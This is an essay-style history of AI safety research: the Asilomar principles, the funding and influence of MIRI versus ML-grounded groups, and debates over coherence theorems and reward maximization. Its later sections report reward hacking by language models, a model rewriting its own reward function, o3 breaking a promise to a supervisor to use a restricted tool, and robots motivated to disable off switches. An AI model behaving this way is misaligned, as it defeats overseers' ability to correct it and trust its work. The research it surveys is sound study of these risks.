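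The conference also produced 23 principles, and the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how. The organizers collected opinions from published reports on AI, condensed them into a list, surveyed the participants in advance and revised the list. Small groups then argued over the wording at the conference, sometimes producing several rival versions of one principle. Everyone voted on every version, and the organizers kept only those with at least 90% support.

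The threshold was so high that slightly more than a tenth of the participants could block any principle, so the ones that passed were bound to be mild. Alexander called most of them platitudes and found it funny to watch brilliant people debate them, though he heard that people at some tables nearly came to blows.

The last five principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) concern the long term:

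- Number 19 advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI.
- Number 20 describes advanced AI as a possible "profound change in the history of life on Earth" that needs matching care.
- Number 21 calls for planning against catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact.
- Number 22 calls for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves rapidly.
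- Number 23 is the only one to mention superintelligence by name. It would allow people to develop it only for the benefit of all humanity.

This was a real advance on the 2015 letter, because the text people signed now mentioned existential risk. Principle 21 is still easy to accept, since someone who thinks the expected impact is close to zero can sign it without having to do anything.

Bengio, LeCun, Hassabis and Sutskever signed the Asilomar AI Principles. By the time the California Legislature endorsed the principles in 2023, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers had signed them. Some had reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with principle 19 but disliked its implication that superhuman AI might arrive very soon. He was much more worried about lost jobs, and about terrorists programming an AI to kill, than about an AI deciding to kill by itself.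 Bengio's published comment was about inequality, which he thought made irresponsible or malicious use of AI more likely. Hibbard (2017) objected in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that the principles required explanations only when AI caused harm or helped to judge a court case.

The superintelligence panel had nine members: Musk, Hassabis, Bostrom, Russell, Tallinn, Kurzweil, the computer scientist Bart Selman, the philosopher David Chalmers and the writer Sam Harris. According to Big Think, they generally agreed that superintelligence was only a matter of time. When each was asked whether it was possible, Musk jokingly said no and the rest said yes.

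That agreement came from an afternoon panel with only one head of a deep-learning laboratory, Hassabis. The Future of Life Institute had put LeCun, Bengio and Jürgen Schmidhuber on a different panel that morning, and Hassabis was the only person on both. The afternoon panel therefore showed that a laboratory leader would discuss superintelligence in public beside Bostrom and Musk, but not whether the builders of neural networks in general agreed with the theorists.

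### An idea about the off switch

Researchers at Asilomar also discussed technical work that dealt directly with Omohundro's chess robot, which disables its off switch because it is certain about its goal. The machines they discussed would instead treat a reward as evidence about what people want and remain uncertain about what that is.

In an invented example, a household robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it leaves the switch alone and the owner stops it only when the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot does better by letting the owner decide.

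The benefit disappears if the robot becomes sure that the plan is good, and a robot that thinks its owner makes many mistakes may again prefer to disable the switch. The robot also has to infer people's values from their behavior, although people often act against those values. According to Alexander, the technical researchers thought the idea was possible but would require rebuilding reinforcement learning from the ground up. The human-preferences experiment of that June was more modest, because its agent maximized its current estimate of the reward as though it were correct.

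### Respectability and research

The two conferences probably helped make concern about AI risk respectable, but only in the sense that researchers could discuss it without embarrassment, because they let famous people see one another agree. Before 2015, a student in Bengio's group at first kept quiet about the concern, and in 2017 Bengio himself signed a document that mentioned existential risk. But Bostrom's book, AlphaGo and Musk's money all arrived in the same few years, and there is no evidence to separate their effects from those of the conferences.

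The change was also incomplete. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Mark Zuckerberg, who employed LeCun, made dismissive comments about AI safety in 2017, the year of the Asilomar principles.

It is harder to show that the conferences changed what deep-learning researchers worked on. Safety research did grow in 2016, when "Concrete Problems" came out and a leading machine-learning conference held a workshop on safety. But Amodei, Steinhardt and Christiano had worried about AI before Puerto Rico, and so had Legg, whose safety team was growing at DeepMind. Respectability made it easier for them to publish, hire and supervise students, and the grants gave some academics a practical reason to take up the subject. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun signed the letter but continued their existing research, a choice most researchers in the 2016 survey would have supported.

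### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023. According to TIME, both now expected human-level AI within five to 20 years and were frightened by the prospect. Hinton left Google that May so he could speak freely about the danger. He said he had previously thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further.

Hinton's main reason came from his own field, where he had spent decades trying to make networks more like the brain because he assumed this would improve them. Language models led him to think that digital networks might already learn better than brains in some respects. A thousand copies of one network can each train on different data and then share the changes to their weights, so every copy gains what the others learned, whereas people have to pass on knowledge slowly, in words. Hinton also noticed that language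 models stored far more knowledge than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain.

Bengio said the abilities of ChatGPT and its successor were a main reason for his own change of mind. In March he signed a call to pause the training of the most powerful systems, and he later made safety the focus of his research. He had heard the arguments from Krueger at least eight years earlier and had been present for the discussions at Asilomar. This earlier exposure may have made it easier for him to change his mind, but it had not been enough to persuade him.

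On 30 May both men signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger says he initiated the statement. Legg, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei also signed it. LeCun did not sign it, though he had signed the 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles.

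## Money, staff and citations before 2020

The conferences in Puerto Rico and Asilomar made it easier for researchers to admit that they worried about AI, but safety research still needed funding and people to do it. Budgets, staff and citations roughly indicate which kind of research had more influence.

Theory-first safety work starts from idealized agents, logic and decision theory, while ML-grounded work starts from the behaviour and training of actual machine-learning systems. The simplest rule is to count all of an organization's money and people under the approach that most of its safety research started from. MIRI then counts as theory-first and the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind as ML-grounded, although several of DeepMind's researchers had trained on AIXI, an idealized agent.

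Four organizations fit the rule badly.

- The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell opened at Berkeley in 2016, combined machine learning with theory about utility. Its possible topics ranged from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do, to the properties of an ideal system of values.
- MIRI assigned half its researchers to machine-learning problems in 2016, and later turned to "engineering-heavy" research that it kept private. Counting all of MIRI as theory-first therefore gives an upper limit for theory.
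- OpenAI spent most of its effort on making AI more capable, so only part of its money went to safety research of any kind.
- The Future of Humanity Institute worked on strategy and policy as well as technical questions. The totals below leave it out, along with the grant of nearly $2 million in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017).

### Small budgets and Musk's $10 million

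MIRI was a small organization for most of the period. By its account, it took in an average of about $1 million a year from 2010 to 2014. Civic Intelligence, which republishes tax filings, lists MIRI's 2014 expenses as $947,787. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015.

That year Elon Musk's money reached a wider group of researchers. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the Future of Life Institute announced its first grants out of Musk's $10 million in July 2015, and Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million in August. The combined sum was nearly seven times what MIRI spent in 2015. Russell received about $340,000. One of the larger grants went to MIRI's own theoretical agenda (MIRI 2016), and MIRI expected the Future of Life Institute's grants to cover about $100,000 of its next budget (MIRI 2015). Because Musk's money supported both kinds of work, the calculations below leave it out.

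### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy's choices are easier to sort because it published the amounts and usually its reasons. It gave Russell's center $5,555,550 over five years, although the timeline lists two. Russell had not planned to announce a center without substantial new funding, so the grant created the center rather than enlarging an existing one. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records a small later award. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records MIRI's third grant, including money added in November 2019.

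| Date | Recipient | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | 1 year |
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $5,555,550 | 5 years |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | 3 years |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | 3 years |
| February 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | 2 years |
| November 2019 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $200,000 | 2 years |

MIRI's three grants total $6.9 million of the $42.7 million granted to all three organizations. The share that went to theory-first work depends on how one classifies OpenAI and Russell's center.

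| Treatment of Russell's center | Theory-first share with OpenAI | Without OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| All ML-grounded | 16% | 55% |
| Half and half | 23% | 77% |
| All theory-first | 30% | 100% |

Whether theory looks like a minority interest or the main one depends on whether the OpenAI grant is counted. Other choices have smaller effects. Open Philanthropy also paid the charity Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative to work with Russell's center, giving $403,890 under *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* and another $705,000 later. Counting both grants as ML-grounded lowers theory's share from 55% to 50% if the OpenAI grant is excluded, and barely changes the 16% share if it is included. The cut-off date matters more than how these grants are classified, because Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $7.7 million in 2020. Including that grant would raise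 the 16% to 29%.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI should be counted only partly as safety funding. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a much broader partnership. Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, was to oversee safety and governance. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI research, and that the main benefit of the grant would come from the partnership rather than the money. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organization that worked only on reducing risk.

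If Russell's center counts as ML-grounded, theory received $6.9 million and ML-grounded work received $5.8 million, excluding the $30 million OpenAI grant. ML-grounded work would then have received more overall if more than about $1.1 million of the grant, or 4%, counted as safety money. If the center is half theory, that threshold rises to 23%. OpenAI had a safety team that was publishing by 2017, so it seems very likely that the safety share passed 4%, and plausible that it passed 23%.

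### Year by year

The next table compares MIRI's spending from all sources with the annual instalments of the grants to Russell's center and OpenAI, in millions of dollars. It goes year by year because totals don't show the order of events. It counts Russell's center as ML-grounded and leaves out the center's small 2019 award.

| Year | MIRI's spending | Russell's center | OpenAI | Theory-first share | Share without OpenAI |
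|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | about 1.0 a year | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2014 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2015 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2016 | about 1.9 | 1.1 | 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 2017 | about 2.5 | 1.1 | 10 | 18% | 69% |
| 2018 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 10 | 24% | 76% |
| 2019 | about 6.0 | 1.1 | 10 | 35% | 84% |

Some of these entries are rough. The first row uses MIRI's average income, and the 2016 figure is the midpoint of a forecast. The 2017 figure is inferred from Open Philanthropy's aim to cover about half of MIRI's budget with $1.25 million a year. The last two come from fundraising appeals by MIRI (2018) and MIRI (2019).

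The early figure is 100% only because the other two organizations had no such grants yet. More surprisingly, theory's share rises after 2017 on either count. MIRI's spending more than doubled in two years, partly because people who had grown rich from cryptocurrency made large donations in 2017. In 2018 it spent as much as it had planned to spend in 2019. MIRI could therefore grow without persuading machine-learning researchers that its problems were the right ones to work on.

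The table also leaves out what DeepMind and OpenAI spent on safety from their own funds. Google paid for DeepMind's safety team, and none of that money passed through a charity. Including this spending would lower the theory-first share, perhaps by a lot, so the column without OpenAI describes charitable funding rather than the whole field.

### The 2016 review

Before making its first grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers to help review MIRI's research: Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Chris Olah, a researcher known for studying what neural networks learn. All four had recently co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," which proposed another research agenda.

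MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months, chosen partly to show what its newer staff could do. Two advisers read each of the first four, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed papers. The fifth result was on logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It was not yet written up, so Christiano and Daniel Dewey judged it from a presentation. Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda would make AI safer.

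The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive, though one paper was a clear exception. Open Philanthropy compared the work as a whole to what a clever graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

The reviewers' reaction hardly settles whether the research was good. MIRI had predicted that they would be unimpressed unless they had much more time for discussion, whether or not it had made progress. If MIRI was right, their reaction was weak evidence either way. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic of the four.

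Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Because of the review, it gave $500,000 for one year instead. The difference of $1 million a year was about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI (2016) still called the award its largest grant to date.

As early as 2016, three of the early researchers who both feared AI and bet on neural networks influenced how fast the main theory-first organization could grow. They only advised the funder, and its own staff shared their doubts. Even so, their role is hard to reconcile with the idea that such people had little say.

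Fourteen months later Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years, even though its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons for the increase. An outstanding machine-learning researcher, whom it did not name, had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the area by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

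### Dewey's assessment

Dewey published his own assessment of what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design" in 2017, between the two grants. This was the attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. An ideal result might look like an improved AIXI. It would have to handle a machine that is part of the world it reasons about, meets copies of itself, and has to trust successors more powerful than it is.

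Dewey drew on the 2016 reviews and on five years of conversations with MIRI's staff. He and his colleagues had also spent over 100 hours trying to write out detailed arguments for the research. They could not produce a version that both captured MIRI's views and persuaded them, so he fell back on a simple one:

1. Advanced AI will have enormous effects, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough.
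2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even small mistakes in the design could be catastrophic.
4. So designers need that account before they build the system.

Dewey agreed with much of this. He thought AIXI and standard decision theory were unsatisfying, mostly for the same reasons as MIRI, and that some mistakes could be catastrophic. But he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would solve these problems.

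His first doubt was whether the theory would apply, and he put the chance that it would at about 25%. He knew of no one who had used a complete set of axioms to predict, explain or fix a fault in a working AI system. One might in principle describe a neural network as an approximation to ideal reasoning, but the description could be too remote from the network to explain how it fails.

Dewey also noticed that few AI researchers supported MIRI's work, even among careful ones who worried about the same dangers. MIRI's unusual style and its distance from universities could explain part of this. He admitted that he considered MIRI's decision theory a significant advance even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. But a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory closely thought well of it, and he had no comparable endorsements for the rest of MIRI's agenda.

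Finally, Dewey gave a 75% chance that other research was more promising, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He based this largely on Christiano's writing. The argument was that an AI would not need to understand human wishes perfectly to know that people object to being killed, and that an AI with a roughly correct understanding would ask before doing anything drastic. Dewey conceded that hardly anyone had tested whether this would work for a system much more capable than people.

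Taking the first two doubts together, he gave a 20% chance that MIRI's theory, if fully developed, would significantly help make advanced AI safe in a world with little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% to account for the other research, although multiplying 20% by 25% would give 5%. The higher figure may partly reflect his respect for MIRI's researchers, whose confidence raised the lowest probability he was willing to give. He thought it would be a mistake to give only a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth than he was.

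A 10% chance was enough for him to want some of the work funded. Few other funders or researchers would take it up if Open Philanthropy did not. MIRI could also use more money immediately, while many other safety projects needed staff time first. However, theory would attract fewer machine-learning researchers to the field. He thought MIRI was already about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

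Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, accepted the summary as decent but disputed its emphasis. He didn't expect AGI software to be free of bugs, and he thought a serious flaw would most likely produce a system that didn't work. He worried about early choices that look small but prove very hard to undo. His example was how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, a design from the early 1970s that still causes security holes. The example shows well how a design mistake can last, but engineers discovered the harm by using C, which is closer to Dewey's picture of how safety researchers would learn.

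### Researchers

MIRI hired more slowly than it planned. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) records that Benja Fallenstein and Soares joined Yudkowsky in April 2014, making a research team of three. Four more people joined in 2015 and Soares moved to management, leaving a team of six, according to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017). By October 2016 two others had agreed to join, and MIRI hoped to reach 13 to 17. In 2017 it set a goal of hiring ten research staff over the next two years, and by late 2018 it had added two. Most of the growth came in 2019, and by the end of that year MIRI had about 30 employees, not all of them researchers.

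Comparable figures for the laboratories are much harder to find, and author lists are a poor substitute. Eight people wrote DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds in 2017, more than MIRI's whole research team at the end of 2015. Eight also wrote OpenAI's 2019 paper on training GPT-2 from human comparisons. But these lists include people who mainly did other work, such as Legg and the language-model researcher Alec Radford, and omit safety researchers who were working on other projects. They suggest that each laboratory could assemble a group about the size of MIRI's earlier team, but they are too unreliable to rank the organizations by size in any particular year.

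MIRI's payroll excludes the mathematicians and computer scientists who studied its agenda in their spare time. By the end of 2014, MIRI had 14 active groups of these volunteers around the world.

### Papers and citations

The best record of what safety researchers published is a database that Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released in 2020. They tried to collect every conventional paper since 2016 from 17 organizations with some focus on the safety of transformative AI, and found about 360. Russell's center, the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and OpenAI contributed the most technical papers, and MIRI was not among the top contributors.

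That is good evidence that ML-grounded groups published more in these years, but it exaggerates the gap in effort. In 2018 MIRI stopped making its research public by default, and the only 2020 papers of its own in the database had first appeared as drafts years before. The database's coverage is thorough only from 2016, after MIRI had set out its main theoretical agenda, and is patchy for forum posts, where much of the theory appeared. For 2019 it lists 92 technical papers from all organizations, or 125 items including posts.

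Citations are harder to use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) addressed machine-learning researchers, who publish far more papers than logicians interested in AI do. It almost certainly had more citations by the end of 2019 than either of MIRI's agendas, but the size of the lead is uncertain because the database uses running totals from Google Scholar, which do not separate citations made before 2020 from later ones.

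Even an exact citation count would partly reflect the size of the field. Suppose that 1% of 20,000 machine-learning papers cite one agenda, and 60% of 50 papers on the theory of agents cite another (invented figures). The first would have 200 citations and the second 30, even though the second did more to shape research in its field. MIRI said it deliberately chose problems that universities and companies were unlikely to take up, so its work was likely to receive few citations.

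The ranking also depends heavily on which papers count as safety research. Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if the safety of transformative AI had motivated it. In a comment on the release, Steinhardt complained that this favoured known safety organizations. The database included one paper that his student Dan Hendrycks wrote with co-authors at DeepMind, but omitted another he wrote the same year without them. The omitted paper had four times as many citations and would have topped the 2019 list.

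Steinhardt also asked what would have happened if MIRI had worked on verification (proving that a neural network will behave within set limits) and other researchers had ignored that work. He expected that the database would have included MIRI's papers, even though it left out one of the two early academic papers that started a productive line of research. Riedel replied that such MIRI papers should not qualify either, and that non-experts could not judge which academic papers had mattered. He added several of the missing papers but expected to drop them later, because people would probably have written them even without fearing transformative AI.

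Riedel's rule makes sense for donors comparing safety organizations, because they need to know what their money adds. But anyone asking what problems researchers worked on also needs Steinhardt's papers, and including them would shift the balance further towards ML-grounded work.

### Words, recruits and assumptions

MIRI had much more influence on the field's vocabulary than one would expect from its budget. Open Philanthropy's advisers and staff generally agreed that it deserved some money for its early, detailed description of the value alignment problem, the problem of giving AI the right goals. Russell made that problem a central theme of his work. His students also worked on corrigibility, MIRI's term for how readily an AI lets people correct it or switch it off, as did DeepMind with the Future of Humanity Institute. In a table of publications, a machine learning paper on switching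 off a learning agent counts against MIRI, even if it answers a question that MIRI helped to pose.

MIRI also recruited people. In its list of accomplishments for 2009, it called LessWrong a key place to find them, and many of its visiting fellows had first heard of MIRI there. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with inspiring or helping a number of useful researchers, and with early support for two training programmes. When Christiano and Katja Grace launched the forecasting project AI Impacts in 2014, their funding came through MIRI. But Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, and had made some reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI, though nobody has counted how many.

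The ML-grounded side had personal influence too. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The two men therefore had many chances to persuade the field's largest charitable funder in person as well as through their papers, though this doesn't show that the grant was a mistake.

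Forum readers' assumptions are the hardest to measure because few of these readers ever wrote a paper, so citation counts don't reflect what they believed. People who found the subject through LessWrong probably learned about expected utility and the paperclip maximizer before they read about any experiment on a neural network, because the site grew out of Yudkowsky's essays.

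## Whether concern about AI risk depended on the utility-maximizer frame

If LessWrong readers mostly learned about AI risk from the paperclip maximizer, their fear may have depended on it. The early researchers who bet on neural networks look like evidence that it did not have to. The argument runs as follows:

1. These people feared that AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. They bet on neural networks.
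3. Their fear did not rest on picturing AI as a utility maximizer.
4. So the fear was separable from the utility-maximizer frame.

The bet on neural networks adds less than it seems to the argument that concern about AI risk didn't depend on the utility-maximizer frame. If people feared AI for reasons unrelated to the frame, their concern didn't depend on it, whatever kind of AI they expected. The bet would matter only if it were hard to believe in both networks and maximizers, and Legg believed in both.

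"Separable" can mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence.

- **Logically separable:** there is a sound argument for the danger that does not use the frame. Anyone can check this by examining the arguments, whoever made them.
- **Personally separable:** some people held the concern without the frame. The evidence is what they wrote and said, preferably at the time.
- **Historically separable:** the concern would have spread even if nobody had proposed the frame. The best evidence would be people who came to fear AI without any contact with the theorists.

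The researchers' own beliefs are direct evidence only about whether people could fear AI without accepting the utility-maximizer frame. Even if a hundred researchers did, that would not show they had a sound argument, because people can hold a true belief for bad reasons.

### The money pump

Yudkowsky argues from decision theory that we should expect powerful AI to look like a utility maximizer. In one of his examples, a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, because each city seems better than the last. The traveller ends up back at the start, $150 poorer and willing to repeat the trip. Philosophers call this a money pump.

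John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent acts like an expected-utility maximizer if its preferences between gambles meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. The traveller breaks this rule.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
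- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B when the other 90% is the same.

If an agent meets all four conditions, one number per outcome is enough to predict every choice it makes. With 100 outcomes, there are 4,950 pairs to compare and infinitely many gambles, but all of the agent's choices among them can be predicted from 100 numbers.

The argument then holds that a superintelligent machine would notice and avoid any money pump that a person could notice. People could therefore never see it choose inconsistently, so it would look to them like an expected-utility maximizer. If maximizers seek resources and resist being switched off, as Omohundro argued, danger seems to follow from intelligence alone.

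### Shah's twitching robot

Rohin Shah, then a researcher at Stuart Russell's center in Berkeley, thought this proved far too much. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, showed how to write a utility function for any way of behaving whatever:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Any agent maximizes a utility function that gives it 1 at every step for doing what it was going to do anyway. One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. It maximizes such a function, and nobody can pump money out of it because it doesn't seem to want anything. An agent that always picks the action starting with the letter "A" is also a maximizer in this sense. If every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function, knowing that a machine is a maximizer doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

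Shah later gave another reason for suspicion. If AI is dangerous, it should also be dangerous in a world without chance, where it could predict everything exactly. But most of the four conditions don't apply in such a world. Little remains except transitivity, which isn't enough to show that a machine will kill everyone.

Shah thought people were likely to build machines with goals, and he was not arguing that AI is safe. He based his expectation on what people want from machines, not on a theorem. He has said that when he wrote the post, he doubted that deep reinforcement learning would lead to AGI, and that as he came to think it more likely, he also came to expect more goal-directed machines.

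Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, broadened the criticism in 2019 by asking what an agent's preferences are about. If they are about states of the world at a single moment, the traveller's round trip is a mistake. But then many ordinary goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, don't count as preferences, because the state of the world at one moment can't show whether they have been met. If preferences can be about whole histories, the goal for the book makes sense, but so does the round trip, because the traveller may like going in circles.

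Ngo also pointed out that nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller comes home older and with new memories, so the last choice was not strictly between the same options as the first. People ignore such differences when they judge one another, but the theorem does not require a machine to ignore them. He concluded that researchers should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk about goal-directedness instead, even though that idea is admittedly subjective.

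### What the replies add

Some defenders of Yudkowsky think Shah refuted a claim that Yudkowsky had not made. They think he meant only that expected utility is the right mathematics for describing an agent that pursues goals. Shah's objection does not refute this version, but this version does not help decide whether training will produce such an agent. Shah answered that many people had taken the stronger claim from Yudkowsky's talks and essays, whatever he had intended.

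Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepted Shah's logic but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued more modestly that coherence pushes agents towards having goals but doesn't guarantee that they will have them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also grants that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. The push is plausible for an agent that already cares a little about results, because it has a reason to stop paying for trades that bring it back to where it started. The twitching robot has no such reason, so coherence pushes an agent towards goals only if it already has some goal.

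In 2026 a defender of the coherence argument pointed out that reinforcement learning usually scores results, so it weeds out agents that waste effort going in circles, along with any odd preference for circular histories. The defender cited that year's attack on Hugging Face as evidence that real systems pursue results. This is a good argument, but as another participant replied, it adds the premise that Shah had said was missing. The argument therefore depends on how developers train AI, and they could train it differently.

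Alex Turner, who had been working on a mathematical version of instrumental convergence, offered a different kind of premise in 2019. Suppose a robot stands at a fork. One path leads to being switched off, and the other leads to three different places. If each of the four endings gets a random value, the best one has a 75% chance of being on the second path. If the second path led to 99 places, the chance would be 99%. Turner proved that most reward functions similarly give a sufficiently farsighted agent a reason to keep its options open. The twitching robot is possible, but its reward function is unusual. Turner granted that developers do not choose reward functions at random. His theorems also describe perfect agents, and a trained network may be far from perfect.

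A forum post from May 2026, *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, shows how a maximizer could be both useful and fairly harmless. Its example is a trading program that scores 1 for copying each legal trade a ruthless profit-maximizer would make, and 1 for staying out of the market whenever the profit-maximizer would break the law. This is a valid utility function, and a program that maximizes it never trades illegally. The hard part would be training it, because a developer can measure profit every day but may wait years for a court to rule on a trade. The post concludes that the argument from maximizers often stands in for more realistic concerns about what is easiest to train and what companies will want to use.

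The philosopher Adam Bales similarly suggests in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that a formal model of how an AGI makes decisions may sometimes matter less than what sort of goals it develops, if any.

The critics have the stronger argument. The coherence theorems don't show that AI will have dangerous goals, and the replies that work all add assumptions about training or about which goals are typical. The danger therefore doesn't logically depend on AI being an expected utility maximizer in the strict sense. It is much harder to separate from the looser idea of a machine that has lasting aims and plans well, since the arguments Christiano and Hubinger developed in 2019 for the more lethal outcomes also relied on that idea.

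### Does training produce a reward maximizer?

AIXI maximizes reward by definition, and some theorists expected trained agents to do the same. Turner (2022) thought they misunderstood what reward does. *Reward is not the optimization target* describes reward as a signal that changes the network by strengthening whatever computation led to it. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is mostly processing rubbish and bins, so those routines grow stronger. The robot may later discover that it could press the button itself. But pressing the button puts no rubbish in the bin, so a robot that has come to care about tidying has no reason to press it.

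The essay weakens any forecast that starts from reward maximization, but it does not remove the danger. In a footnote, Turner relays researcher Quintin Pope's remark that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values. Protecting its values is one of Omohundro's drives, and this robot would have it even though it does not seek reward.

According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern disputed the essay's main claim, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly towards actions that earned reward, and to agents that do not use a separate model of their environment.

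By 2025 language models were often caught cheating on programming tasks, and people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. Turner (2025) replied in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* that the models were mostly finding unintended solutions, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into a program, rather than pursuing the reward signal itself. In an Anthropic experiment designed to lead a model to rewrite its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

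He did admit that he had been wrong in 2022 to assume that an agent would develop other values before it learned what reward was, as children come to love their friends long before they hear about dopamine. A language model has already learned about reward from text by the time reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, though he still did not expect it to arise spontaneously.

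OpenAI and the research group Apollo then measured something close to it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. One copy learned that its grader preferred one way of writing a loop in Python and that OpenAI's leaders preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy used the first style 80% of the time and the second used it 30% of the time (invented figures), the 50-point difference would measure how far the model sided with the grader.

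They applied this to several stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The model sided with the grader more at later stages, while its deference to other authorities changed fairly little. Its honesty also came to depend much more on what it thought the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it could not finish the job without that tool. Late in training, whether it kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader valued honesty or finished work.

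This counts against the confident version of Turner's view, but it doesn't show that models are utility maximizers like AIXI. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether the model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Reward-seeking in this sense is a tendency that varies in strength, and one can worry about it without assuming a fixed utility function. The time horizon over which a model seeks reward may matter more. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that a model seeking reward for a single action might be less likely to take over than one seeking it across a whole task, even though the two usually behave alike.

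### The early researchers, one by one

The table shows how much each early researcher relied on the utility-maximizer frame before 2020, and whether they had already met the people who promoted it.

| Person | Use of the frame | Contact with the theorists |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Yes, with reward in place of utility | Praised the Singularity Institute in his 2008 thesis |
| Hassabis | Unknown | Met Yudkowsky through Legg by 2010 |
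| Amodei | Loose, expected systems to score alternatives | Had read some of Yudkowsky by about 2005 |
| Steinhardt | Rejected it | Argued with Yudkowsky in 2013 |
| Christiano | Loose, feared "optimizers" with simple goals | Worked with MIRI from about 2012 |
| Cannell | Little sign of it | Wrote on LessWrong |
| Gwern | Unclear | Took part in LessWrong |

Legg is only a partial counterexample to the third premise, because his argument for danger depended mainly on a machine's power. He is a much clearer counterexample to the claim that thinking about maximizers kept people away from deep learning, since he bet on networks earlier than almost anyone, after years of work on AIXI. If the frame discouraged others, it must have done so together with something else, such as Yudkowsky's belief that people had to understand intelligence before they could build it.

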